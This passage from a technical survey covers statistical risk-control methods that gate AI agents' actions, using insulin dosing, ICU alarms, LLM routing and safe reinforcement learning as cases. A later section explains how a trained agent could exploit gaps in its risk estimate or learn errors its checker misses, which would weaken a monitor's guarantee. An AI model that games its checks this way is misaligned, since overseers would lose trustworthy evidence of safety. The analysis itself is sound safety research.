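A clinic that wants assurance about its own threshold needs a different guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the average risk at that threshold must be at most α. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides this guarantee by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its average risk is above α. The clinic may use a threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

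For a violation that either happens or does not, the test uses the exact binomial probability. If the true risk were 5%, the probability of seeing at most k violations in 99 cases would be:

| Violations, at most | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 2 | 12.2% |
| 4 | 44.5% |

With δ = 0.05, a threshold fixed in advance passes with at most one violation. The average guarantee allowed four, which leaves the same 44% of clinics over budget, as the last row shows.

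These figures apply to a single threshold. A clinic that tests several can use the union bound again by dividing δ by the number of candidates, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 99 cases, the correction soon becomes too strict for any threshold to pass. Testing nine thresholds requires a probability below 0.56% for each, and even a threshold with no violations has a probability of 0.62%.

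Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The clinic orders the thresholds before looking at the data, usually from most to least cautious, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. With a safe fallback and closely spaced thresholds, the clinic can therefore move to less cautious thresholds until a second violation appears. The average true risk across clinics is then about 2% instead of 5%, so the gate intervenes more often than the budget requires.

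### The cost of searching many thresholds

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) measured this drawback on a real task. Intensive-care monitors raise alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, and 71% of the alarms in the dataset were false. The system can keep an alarm, silence it or leave it for human review. The requirement is that, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of silenced alarms are genuine.

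Syed and Yasaei's policy used two thresholds to decide which alarms to silence, one for the probability that an alarm was genuine and one for signal quality. They declared a grid of 885 threshold combinations. With a Bonferroni correction for that many candidates, a policy must silence at least 191 calibration alarms without a mistake to pass, compared with 59 for a policy fixed in advance. When they selected a policy on one part of the data and checked it on another, the large grid produced an approved policy in 1 of 15 runs. A grid of 30 probability thresholds produced one in 7 runs, and also using the first part of the data to choose the grid raised this to 8.

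When the threshold was the largest one whose observed risk was at most 5%, the policy exceeded the risk budget on new data in two thirds of runs. With an exact bound for each candidate but no correction for the number of candidates, the policy still exceeded the budget in 3 of the 14 runs where one was approved. Every policy that Learn then Test approved stayed within the budget.

Fixed-sequence testing in the natural order, starting from the most cautious threshold, would not have helped, because the risk is measured only on silenced alarms. That threshold silenced none, so there was no evidence about its risk and testing would have stopped at the first step. The insulin gate avoids this problem if its budget covers all decisions, because every calibration case then counts at every threshold.

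The budget limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, so the number of emergencies a policy misses also depends on how many alarms it silences. In the main runs, the system silenced 105 of 4,323 genuine alarms under a 5% budget and 690 under a 10% budget. Doubling the budget increased missed emergencies more than sixfold because the looser policy also silenced many more alarms in total.

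### When the fallback can fail

The proof of the average guarantee fails if the fallback sometimes causes a violation that the baseline would have avoided. Making the gate more cautious can then turn a harmless case into a violation, so the loss is no longer monotone. Without monotonicity, conformal risk control has no guarantee, and its average risk can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

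*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) gives an example in which calibrating the threshold on data exceeds the risk budget. There are 100 thresholds, each with a true risk of 10% and independent violations, and one further option that is perfectly safe. With 99 cases and a budget of α = 0.05, each bad threshold has about a 2.5% chance of showing four or fewer violations. There is about a 92% chance that at least one does, in which case the rule selects a bad threshold instead of the safe option. The average risk is therefore 9.2%, nearly twice the budget.

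With m candidate thresholds and n cases, the average risk is provably at most α plus a term of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds, the average risk can exceed α by at most 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. This rate provably cannot be improved for the rule in general.

The example is extreme, since neighbouring thresholds usually lead to almost the same decisions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a way to use this similarity by splitting the original proof into two steps. The first shows that monotone losses make the selection rule stable, meaning that leaving out one case does not worsen the average loss. The second shows that stability keeps the risk at or below α. Even without monotone losses, a rule can be nearly stable, and its risk then exceeds α by no more than its instability.

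Risk-controlled post-processing calibrates the threshold on data. As the threshold moves up past the cases one at a time, in order of score, the violation count rises by one where only the baseline fails, falls by one where only the fallback fails, and otherwise stays the same. If the fallback is better on average, the count climbs steadily, and leaving out one case shifts the point where it crosses the budget by only a few places. If the largest such shift is K places among n cases, the excess risk is at most 2K/(n + 1) on average. With 5,000 cases and an average K of 10, this bound is 0.4 percentage points.

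K provably grows no faster than log n on average, so the excess is of order log n / n. This requires independent cases without tied scores, a fallback whose average risk is below α, a baseline whose average risk is above α, and scores that reflect a real reduction in risk. The rate is much faster than √(log m / n), but the constant in the proof is 48/λ², where λ is the smallest average risk reduction among all but the lowest-scoring cases. Even at λ = 1, the highest possible value, the bound on the excess for 5,000 cases is about 8 percentage points. At λ = 0.1, the bound is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. The result explains why the excess should vanish quickly as data accumulate, but a designer cannot use it to certify a gate calibrated on a typical number of cases.

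An exact guarantee is still possible if the designer counts a case as a violation whenever it would be a violation at the chosen threshold or at any more cautious threshold. Conformal risk control then works as before. The drawback is that every failure of the fallback counts against the budget, even in cases that the baseline would handle correctly.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) avoids the problem through its definition of loss. Its system switches between two language models, a primary model chosen for usefulness or low cost and a more careful guardian. The primary model acts alone if its top answer leads the others by a set margin. Otherwise the guardian chooses among the answers within that margin of the top one. The loss is the guardian's highest score for any answer minus its highest score for an answer within the margin. Widening the margin admits more answers and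 never increases this loss, so the guarantee on the average loss is exact. However, the guarantee only limits departures from the guardian's judgement and does not cover harms that the guardian's scores miss.

### Results on X-rays and exam questions

A test of risk-controlled post-processing used chest X-rays from patients with COVID-19, pneumonia, another lung problem or none. The policy chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and further testing. Each combination of action and illness had a loss from 0 to 10, and a loss at or above a cutoff counted as a violation. The baseline was already cautious. It listed the plausible diagnoses and picked the action with the smallest worst-case loss among them.

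Further testing never has a loss above 6, so it is always a safe fallback when the cutoff is 7. In this setting, the baseline's risk was 4%. The method changed no decisions with a risk budget of 5%, but with a budget of 2% it changed 6% of decisions and lowered the risk to 2%. The average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63, whereas sending everyone for further testing would have raised it to 3.42.

With lower cutoffs, none of the actions was always safe, so the fallback was the action with the lowest estimated risk. The table compares the method with random mixing, which ignores the score and uses the fallback with a fixed probability. Both methods met the 10% budget to the nearest percentage point. All figures are averages over 20 runs.

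| A violation is a loss of at least | Baseline's risk | Agreement with the baseline | Agreement under random mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 91% | 78% |
| 3 | 19% | 89% | 78% |
| 2 | 24% | 84% | 81% |

The method's advantage over random mixing depends on how much the score can distinguish. In a simplified version with two diagnoses and two actions, the method reached 97% agreement and random mixing reached 96%.

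The second test used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The baseline was a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that answered immediately. The fallback was a larger one, Qwen3-32B, that reasoned at length before answering. A wrong answer counted as a violation. The developers calibrated the threshold on 5,000 questions. Both methods again met each budget on average.

| Error budget | Questions left to the small model | Under random mixing | Computing saved compared with random mixing |
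|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 9% | 12% |
| 30% | 52% | 37% | 19% |
| 35% | 75% | 64% | 18% |

The larger model was wrong on 23.4% of questions, so it was not a safe fallback. Under the exact version of the guarantee, those errors would use up all but 1.6 percentage points of a 25% budget, leaving little room for questions that only the small model gets wrong. The developers used the ordinary rule instead and say that they did not verify the conditions for the log n / n result.

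In an experiment on synthetic data, the true risks were known, so the method could be compared with the best possible policy. The risk budget was 18%, with 250 training cases and 200 calibration cases. When a safe fallback existed, the method reduced the risk from 23.2% to 17.5% with 89.6% agreement, compared with 91.4% for the best policy. Without a safe fallback, agreement was 62.9%, compared with 64.7% for the best policy, but the average risk was 18.6%, slightly over budget.

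These results support the average guarantee and show that a targeted gate can preserve more of the baseline than random switching. The published risks are averages over repeated runs, so they do not show how often a single calibrated gate exceeds its risk budget.

### What an average can hide

The average risk can be within budget even when a minority of cases are dangerous, as with the average risk in a bin. If 96% of an insulin device's decisions had a risk of 3% and the other 4%, made during exercise, had a risk of 50%, the average would be 4.9%, within a 5% budget. A gate with τ = 0.25 and an accurate risk estimate would block the doses during exercise.

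Syed and Yasaei found a milder version of this in their alarm data. Some recordings had no usable pulse signal, only the heart's electrical activity. In those recordings, 16 of the 213 silenced alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) in recordings with every type of signal. The overall risk stayed within the 5% budget. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examined prediction intervals for the course of Alzheimer's disease. The intervals contained the true outcome at the guaranteed rate overall, but fell short for the highest-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and error level.

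A designer who knows which groups matter can calibrate a threshold for each. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that this keeps the average risk within budget in every group, under the same conditions as before. For a budget of 5%, each group needs at least 19 cases of its own. With fewer, the rule always uses the fallback for that group. The paper shows that any other non-random rule that uses only the group's own data, and is valid for every population, must also choose the most cautious option when it has seen so few cases and no violations among them.

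Groups can also overlap, as adolescents and people who exercise do. Aldirawi and Guo calibrate each group separately and combine the results in the cautious direction, which preserves every group's guarantee but can be stricter than necessary. Dividing patients by every combination of traits instead quickly leaves too few cases in each group. Eight yes-or-no traits produce 256 groups, which need at least 4,864 cases even if the cases are spread evenly. Dividing further approaches a separate guarantee for every record, which Barber showed is impossible without assumptions about how risk varies.

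If the fallback is always safe, the gate can switch to it whenever either the calibrated threshold or a fixed limit τ on the estimated risk is crossed. The extra interventions can only remove violations, so the average guarantee still holds however poor the estimate is. The limit τ gives some protection in rare situations, to the extent that the estimate is accurate there.

Exchangeability is harder to achieve for a device that acts every three minutes. If a clinic took one randomly chosen decision from each of 99 patients, the guarantee would cover one randomly chosen decision for a new patient from the same population, but not the worst hour of that patient's day. The guarantee also requires the new patient's readings to come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and they may not, because the gate's doses affect later sensor readings. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends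 the calibration to policies that change their own data.

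## Does the guarantee survive when the agent's own choices change the data?

The guarantee for the risk gate survives if the error bound covers every situation and dose, because the risk estimate is then accurate to within ε whichever doses a new policy selects. A threshold calibrated on average risk may not stay valid, because it was set for the mix of situations and doses in the calibration data, and deploying a more ambitious policy changes that mix. The clinic also usually chooses the new policy using the same data, which can make the policy's risk look smaller than it is.

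### Choosing the policy that looks safe

Suppose a clinic has ten new dosing policies, each with a true risk of 8%, and a risk budget α of 5%. It tests each policy on a separate set of 100 simulated patients and deploys the most ambitious policy that causes at most five violations.

A single policy passes this test with a probability of 18%, but the probability that at least one of the ten passes is 86%. The policy the clinic deploys will have caused 4.2 violations on average, so its risk appears to be 4.2% when it is really 8%. Each test is unbiased on its own, but the selection introduces bias because only a policy with a lucky sample passes.

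With 1,000 patients per policy, the chance that any of the ten policies will pass falls well below 1%. Learn then Test also handles this problem by correcting for the number of candidates, but its calibration cases must come from the same distribution that the chosen policy will face.

### Data from the old policy

The clinic's records come from the policy it used before. If that policy gave a large dose in 10% of cases and the new one gives it in 60%, an average over those records puts too little weight on outcomes after large doses.

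When both policies are fixed in advance, this is an ordinary covariate shift, and the clinic can correct it by reweighting the data. *Feedback covariate shift* is harder to correct because the new policy was learned from the earlier data. A few unlucky patients in the first round change the doses in the second, which change the data for the third, so the cases are neither independent nor exchangeable.

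*Conformal Policy Control* starts from the fact that the clinic doesn't know how patients will respond to a dose, but does know how often each policy would give it. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the old, safe policy takes action a in a given situation, and π₁(a) the same probability for the new policy. The average loss under the new policy is then the average over the old data of

π₁(a) / π₀(a) × loss

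If the new policy gives a large dose six times as often, each violation after a large dose counts six times.

### Capping the new policy

The method does not have to accept or reject the new policy as a whole. It caps the ratio at a number β and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(a) ∝ min(π₁(a), β · π₀(a))

The table shows an invented case with three actions in a single situation. The doses have true risks of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30.

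| Policy | No dose | Small dose | Large dose | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.078 |
| β = 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| β = 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.111 |
| New policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.196 |

For β = 1, the smaller of the two probabilities is 0.10 for no dose, 0.30 for a small dose and 0.10 for a large dose. These add up to 0.50, so dividing by 0.50 gives the row in the table. This rescaling can push the final ratio above β. Here the capped policy gives a large dose twice as often as the safe policy does. A β of 1/6 or less reproduces the safe policy, and a β of 6 or more reproduces the new one.

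The clinic doesn't know the true risks, so it has to find β from the safe policy's data:

1. Start with a small β and weight each recorded case by π_β(a) / π₀(a).
2. Add one imaginary violation with the largest weight that any case could have. It stands in for the next patient, like the extra 1 in conformal risk control.
3. Divide the total weight of the violations by the total weight of all cases.
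4. If the result is at most α, try the next larger β. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

Suppose the safe policy has produced 1,000 cases: 600 with no dose and 6 violations, 300 with a small dose and 15 violations, and 100 with a large dose and 30 violations. The budget is 10%, and β rises in steps of 0.1. At β = 1.1 the weighted risk is 0.098, which passes. At β = 1.2 it is 0.102, so the search stops and the clinic uses 1.1. The deployed policy gives a large dose in about 22% of cases. Without the imaginary violation, the weighted risk at β = 1.2 would have been exactly 0.100, which passes.

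The direction of the search matters because the estimated risk may not rise steadily with β. If it rose above 10% and then dipped below 10% again at β = 3, a search for the largest β that looks safe would pick 3. The cautious search would stop before reaching 3, when the estimated risk first exceeded 10%.

For text or molecules, there are too many possible actions to calculate the rescaled probabilities. The agent can instead draw an action from the new policy, accept it with probability min(1, β · π₀(a) / π₁(a)), and draw again if it rejects the action. In the example, it would always accept no dose or a small dose, and accept a large dose 18% of the time. This is also a gate, but it rejects actions for being unusual under the safe policy, regardless of their risk, so it would hold back even a harmless dose if the safe policy rarely gave it.

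### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.6 in the paper bounds the average loss of the deployed policy by

α + max(α, B − α) · s

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how unstable the choice of β is. To find s, compare the β chosen after leaving out one case with the β chosen after leaving out another, where the cases include the new one. The difference, divided by the smaller of the two, must be at most s on average for every such pair. For violations that either happen or don't, B is 1. With a budget of 10% and s = 0.02, the theorem therefore limits the average risk to 11.8%.

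The stability term is the remaining selection bias. If leaving out one case instead of another hardly changes β, the choice of β can't depend much on which patients happened to be lucky. A 2% change in β also changes the probability of any action by at most about 2%. This smoothness comes from the agent's own policy, so the designer can verify it. The paper's companion result for ordinary thresholds instead requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, which depends on an environment the designer doesn't control.

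The theorem requires that the safe policy's true average risk be within the budget and that every policy give some probability to any action another policy might take. The insulin controller of Liu and colleagues doesn't meet the second condition, because it always gives the highest-ranked dose. Old records can't show what would have happened after a dose the safe policy never gave. A designer can meet the condition by mixing a little of the safe policy into the new one, provided the safe policy varies its doses.

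The theorem also requires exact weights. After several rounds, the exact weight of a case depends on every order in which the cases could have arrived, and 20 cases can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. In practice the method treats all past policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, and the theorem covers neither approximation.

Finally, the situations must keep coming from the same distribution. This is reasonable for separate medical questions, but less so for insulin dosing, where each dose affects the next reading. A clinic could treat a whole day as one case, with the day's doses as a single action, but the weight would then be a product of 480 ratios. If each ratio were 1.1, the product would be about 7 × 10¹⁹, and one day could outweigh all the others. Choosing at random between a few controller settings once a day would keep the weights manageable.

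### Three tests of the average guarantee

The first experiment used answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave to medical questions and that GPT-4o split into separate claims. The system removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. This loss is not monotone, because a stricter threshold can increase it. For example, if an answer has three true claims and one false claim with the highest score, removing the true claims raises the loss from 25% to 100%. A cautious search for the threshold kept the average loss at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the competing methods. No policy changed in this test, so it supports the direction of the search but not the reweighting.

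The second experiment did involve feedback. A model learned to predict robot arm movements, the noise of aircraft wing sections or the use of healthcare, and chose which records to learn from next. It favoured the records it was most uncertain about, which were often infeasible under an artificial constraint. Conformal policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% budget while the prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control.

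In the third experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. After each round, the developers trained the model further on the results. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. Capping the policy kept this share under the chosen limit, and limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

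A budget of 60% would be far too high for insulin dosing, but in this test an infeasible sequence only uses up one evaluation and harms nobody. The experiment therefore shows that a cap can make exploration more efficient, not that a policy can improve much under a budget of 1% or 5%.

### A guarantee for the policy that the clinic deploys

The theorem limits the average risk over possible datasets, so the policy that a particular clinic deploys can still exceed the risk limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims for a stronger guarantee, in which the deployed policy's risk in each round exceeds α with probability at most δ.

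They apply one correction to all candidates. For each candidate policy, take its true risk minus its estimated risk, and let T be the largest of these differences. If q is a number that T exceeds with probability at most δ, the clinic may deploy any policy for which

estimated risk + q ≤ α

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates understate no candidate's risk by more than q, so every policy that passes is within budget, regardless of how the clinic chooses among them. The rule has the same form as the stricter gate, ρ̂ + ε ≤ τ, but it applies to whole policies instead of single doses.

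In the example with ten policies and δ = 0.05, q is 6 percentage points, which is more than the 5% budget, so no policy could pass. With 1,000 patients per policy, q falls to about 2 points, and a policy would need an estimated risk of about 3% or less to pass. The correction needed is often smaller when the clinic evaluates all candidates on the same data, because similar policies tend to have similar errors. A Bonferroni correction does not account for this similarity.

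Nobody knows the true risks, so Guo and colleagues estimate q with a bootstrap. They multiply each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, using the same number for that case across all candidates. They then add up the contributions for each candidate and record the largest total. They repeat this many times (2,000 in two of the experiments) and set q to the value that a fraction δ of these maxima exceed. The usual bootstrap redraws whole cases, which would disrupt the order in which earlier results influenced later policies.

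They also replace the mixture approximation for the weights with a calculation from a table that has a row for each policy and a column for each case. Each entry is the probability that the policy would have chosen the action taken in that case. They rescale the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, and use the last row as the weights. In a check with 70 cases, the estimated risk was 2.63%, compared with 2.44% using exact weights for the same sequence of policies.

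This practical version has only an asymptotic guarantee. As the data grow without limit, the probability of exceeding the budget falls to δ or less, but the theorem gives no bound on that probability for any particular number of cases. It also assumes that the policies settle down, meaning that their average squared distance from some fixed policy shrinks to zero. The guarantee is therefore weakest early on, when the policy is changing fastest and the clinic has the least data. Every policy must also give every action at least some minimum probability, which rules out a hard gate. Guo and colleagues warn against reading the result as an unconditional guarantee for finite samples.

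### Bandits, safety questions and medical claims

Guo and colleagues ran four experiments, but only the first two included real feedback from data to policy.

| Task | Violation | Budget α | δ | Does feedback change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Missing a malignant tumour | 4% | 10% | Yes |
| Choice of investment | Picking the worst of six assets | 10% | 10% | Yes |
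| SafetyBench questions | A wrong answer, among those given | 10% | 20% | No, the sequence of models is fixed |
| Medical claims | A false claim, among those kept | Various | 20% | No, nothing changes |

The first two tasks are contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a case, picks one action and learns only the result of that action. The diagnosis task started with 50 cases and added 20 per round, and the investment task started with 300 and added 50. Over 500 runs of each task, the high-probability method had the lowest risk of any method compared and kept it within budget in the required share of runs. It was somewhat less accurate than the other methods in diagnosis but earned about as much from investments.

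In a test on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, a small language model could answer or abstain, and the developers replaced it ten times with a version that had more training. The method stayed within the required limits for every version across 200 repetitions. However, the gate gave rejected answers a probability of zero, so the theorem does not cover this result.

Learn then Test, which ignores the change of model, did well on the same task when it started with 512 or 1,024 answers from the original model. When it started with 4,096, it exceeded the 10% budget in later rounds, because the extra answers gave a more precise estimate of the risk of a model that was no longer in use. Only about 1,300 new answers had arrived by the last round, so nearly four fifths of the data still came from the original model, compared with just over a third when the method started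 with 512.

For the medical claims, Guo and colleagues randomly split 4,805 answers 1,000 times, using 3,363 for calibration and the rest for testing. Their method met the budget in at least the required 80% of splits. The cautious search from *Conformal Policy Control* retained more claims but did not meet the budget often enough, because it controls only the average. Learn then Test was safe but much stricter. In a comparison across values of δ, it stayed within budget in nearly every run, even at δ = 0.4, where only 60% was required.

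### A bound that holds at every moment

The guarantee of Guo and colleagues applies to each round separately. With δ = 0.10, a clinic that updates its policy 20 times should expect to exceed its risk budget in up to two rounds. An organisation that checks its error rate all day needs an *anytime-valid* bound, which holds at all times simultaneously.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, construct a guarantee for language models that a hospital or law firm keeps training on its own data. An automatic checker labels each answer as correct or incorrect, and the organisation releases an answer only if the model's uncertainty score is below a threshold. The budget α limits the share of released answers that fail the check.

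The method works like a bet on each of 15 possible thresholds:

1. Each threshold starts with a capital of 1.
2. Whenever an answer falls below a threshold, that threshold's capital grows a little if the answer passes the check and shrinks if it fails.
3. The size of the bet depends only on earlier results. If the threshold's true failure rate is α or more, the capital therefore cannot grow on average.
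4. By Ville's inequality, the capital of such a threshold ever reaches a level c with probability at most 1/c. The method approves a threshold when its capital reaches a high level, and uses the loosest one approved so far.

With δ = 0.05, the capital must reach 600. For a budget of 20%, each answer that passes multiplies the capital by up to 1.06, so a threshold with no failures needs about 106 answers. For a budget of 5%, it needs about 2,300, because the method's bets are very small when the budget is small. A fixed-size binomial test at the same confidence level would need 125. Much of this delay comes from the cautious betting rule, since the largest allowed bet would bring the capital to 600 in about 250 answers. Khosravi and Huo shortened the wait in their experiments by building up capital on calibration data before deployment.

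The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers is at most α plus a margin at every moment. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of answers released so far. The guarantee doesn't require the cases to be exchangeable, and it allows the model to change between rounds. But it does require an approved threshold to remain safe, and further training could break this condition by making the model worse. A second version of the method therefore cancels all approvals at fixed intervals and starts again, which uses about 100 to 400 rounds each time.

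The failure rate stayed within the budget in all 480 runs on stored answers from eight benchmarks, all 100 runs based on models that continued to train, and all 160 runs with questions in deliberately difficult orders. At the main budgets tested, the method released about 53% of answers on average in the stored-answer runs, and at least half in every test based on models that continued to train.

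In 9 of the 16 tests with difficult orders, Khosravi and Huo's method released nothing in any run. This contradicts their conclusion that it was the only one of the ten methods they compared that was safe and released answers in every test. Its perfect record on the difficult orders therefore partly reflects refusal. Two of the competing methods refused about as often and still exceeded the budget in 4 of the 16 tests, so the bound does offer some extra protection.

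### Checking between updates

Another way to avoid outdated data is to judge each policy only by its own recent runs. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this during training. Its gate applies to policy updates rather than single actions, and determines before each update whether it should increase reward or only reduce cost.

The designer first specifies what acceptable costs look like. The specification sets a minimum share of runs with no cost, a maximum share that reach the cost limit, and a preferred distribution for the runs in between. The gate then computes

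U = reference risk + c · D

where D measures how far the recent runs depart from the specification and c sets how cautious the gate is. If U is within a limit, the next update pursues reward. Otherwise it ignores reward until the costs recover.

Suppose the specification requires at least 60% of runs to have no cost and at most 2% to reach the limit, and a recent batch has 50% and 8%. The batch misses the first target by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, which adds 0.16 to D. For the runs in between, the method uses the kernelized Stein discrepancy, which compares a sample with a reference distribution without first estimating the distribution the sample came from.

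Chemingui and colleagues prove that the next policy stays within the risk limit with high probability if c is large enough for the size of the update. The required c is inversely proportional to D, so it grows without limit as the runs approach the specification. The term c · D acts as a margin that absorbs the effect of the update, and this margin is zero when a policy matches the specification perfectly.

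The agents trained for 10 million steps on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the share of runs within the limit during the last fifth of training, followed by the average reward of those runs. CPO limits the average cost, and EVO models the extreme costs directly.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%; 19.21 | 98.8%; 3.68 | 98.7%; 9.77 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%; 47.16 | 99.0%; 44.27 | 99.2%; 46.15 |
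| CarGoal1 | 25.7%; 22.86 | 99.7%; 3.23 | 99.8%; 12.65 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%; 18.24 | 99.5%; 15.64 | 99.7%; 16.77 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and earned more reward on every task, with the largest gains on the two goal tasks. It also worked with as few as 8 runs per update, but a batch that small gives little evidence about rare failures. Eight runs without a violation are compatible with a risk of up to 31%, and 32 such runs with a risk of up to 9%. The safety record is probably due in large part to small updates and to the specification, which can push the policy away from high costs before it reaches the limit.

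### Changes from outside, and policies that exploit the estimate

Reweighting corrects for changes in how often the agent takes each action, but it can't detect a change in the patients. In the example with three doses, the clinic settled on β = 1.1 and an average risk of 9.6%. If its patients then began a month of daytime fasting and the risk of a large dose rose from 0.30 to 0.50, the average risk would rise to 13.9%. The weights would stay the same because neither policy had changed. *Conformal Policy Control* recommends monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating, as the drift controller of Lamaakal and colleagues does for classifiers. A monitor that relies on observed violations can react only after some have occurred.

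Training can also teach the agent to exploit errors in its own risk estimate. Liu and colleagues' insulin controller learns from a reward that falls as the estimated risk of a dose rises. If a gap in the data makes one of two equally dangerous doses look safe, training will favour that dose and the gate will allow it. This is the selection bias described at the start of the section, but on a larger scale, because training in effect compares a vast number of policies instead of ten.

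Conformal policy control gives some protection here. It counts recorded violations instead of estimated ones, makes no assumption about how the new policy was trained, and limits how much more often the agent can take any action than the safe policy did. The protection is lost if the agent has learned to influence the record of violations. Khosravi and Huo train their models on answers that passed the automatic checker, and they use the same checker as evidence for the bound. If the checker catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 5% of released answers, 6.25% of released answers are wrong. If the model learns to make mistakes that the checker misses, and the catch rate falls to 40%, the same 5% flag rate means that 12.5% are wrong. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee concerns only what the checker measures, and they leave imperfect checkers to future work.

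## Does a limit on risk at each step make a whole run safe?

A limit on the risk of each decision keeps a whole run safe only if the limit is very small and an action that meets it is always available. Both conditions are hard to satisfy for the insulin device, because small risks add up over 480 decisions a day, and a dose that is harmless for the next three minutes can leave the patient without a safe option an hour later.

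### How small risks add up

Suppose every dose has a true risk of 0.001, whatever has happened so far. The probability of a day of 480 doses without a violation is then 0.999⁴⁸⁰, or about 62%, so the patient has about a 38% chance of at least one violation.

| True risk of each decision | Chance of a violation in a day | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.5% | 13% |
| 0.0001 | 4.7% | 76% |
| 0.001 | 38% | Almost 100% |
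| 0.01 | 99% | Almost 100% |

If no decision has a true risk above τ, a run of T decisions is free of violations with probability at least (1 − τ)^T. The decisions need not be independent, because the true risk takes the record so far into account. By the union bound, the chance of a violation is also at most T times τ. A designer who wants to keep the daily risk below 5% and divides it equally among 480 decisions can therefore allow each one a risk of about 0.0001. The default threshold of 0.25 in the glucose experiments, read as a probability, would allow a 94% chance of a violation within half an hour, or 10 decisions. Most doses carry far less risk than the threshold, but a guarantee has to cover a policy whose every decision reaches it.

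A threshold this small is useful only if the risk estimate is equally precise, because the plain gate admits doses with a true risk of up to τ + ε. With τ = 0.0001 and the error bound of 0.043 from the earlier example, the guarantee would still allow a 59% chance of a violation within an hour. Even with the exact binomial bound, showing that one dose in one situation has a risk of at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 cases without a violation. Showing this for 10,000 cells at once takes about 122,000 such cases per cell, or nearly 7,000 patient-years of readings in total.

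### How every dose can pass and the run still fail

In Liu and colleagues' theory, the risk of a dose covers only the next reading, three minutes later, but the dose's main effect can come an hour later. The table shows an invented case in which the device gives a large dose at ten decisions in a row, with a threshold of 0.25 and perfect risk estimates.

| Minutes since the first dose | Glucose | Risk of no dose | Risk of a large dose | Device gives |
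|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Large dose |
| 27 | 180 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Large dose |
| 75 | 95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No dose |
| 84 | 76 | 0.45 | 0.46 | No dose |

All ten large doses pass, because none of them can cause a low reading within three minutes. By the time the risk exceeds the threshold, it is almost the same for every dose. The device then gives no insulin, which is the least risky action, but it cannot remove the insulin already in the body. The risk of 0.45 is therefore not an estimation error, and a better predictor of the next reading would not have lowered it.

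The theorem on agreement and intervention excludes this situation by its third assumption, that at least one dose has an estimated risk below τ. This is a modest requirement for a single decision, but requiring it throughout a run presupposes that the device has never brought the patient into a state like the one in the last row, which is a large part of what a designer wants to prove. Control engineers call the missing property *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if a safe action exists now and the controller takes it, a safe action will also exist at the next step.

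The usual way to get this property is to redefine risk. The gate estimates the chance of any violation during the rest of the run if the device takes the proposed action and the fallback policy then takes over. Suppose the fallback gives no more insulin. After two large doses, it can probably still prevent low glucose, so the gate allows a third. After nine, it probably cannot, so the gate blocks the tenth, and it may well block the fifth. This stops the device while withholding insulin can still help prevent low glucose.

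### Keeping a running balance

SOOPER, the stricter gate that Wendl and colleagues designed for robots that are still learning, applies this test to a cost instead of a probability. If each low reading costs 1, the condition for letting the learned policy act is

cost so far + pessimistic cost of the fallback from here on < d

where d is the cost limit for the run. To make the second term pessimistic, SOOPER simulates the fallback in its learned model and adds a penalty at every step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. With the right penalty, the result is at least as high as the cost under the worst model that the data still allow, and the algorithm does not have to search for that model.

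The safety proof has four steps:

1. By assumption, the fallback's expected cost from the start of the run is within d under every plausible model.
2. Whenever the learned policy acts, the test has shown that the fallback could take over at the next step and keep the expected total below d.
3. If the next action fails the test, the fallback takes over for the rest of the run, so the estimate of its future cost still applies.
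4. If no action ever fails, the cost so far never reaches d.

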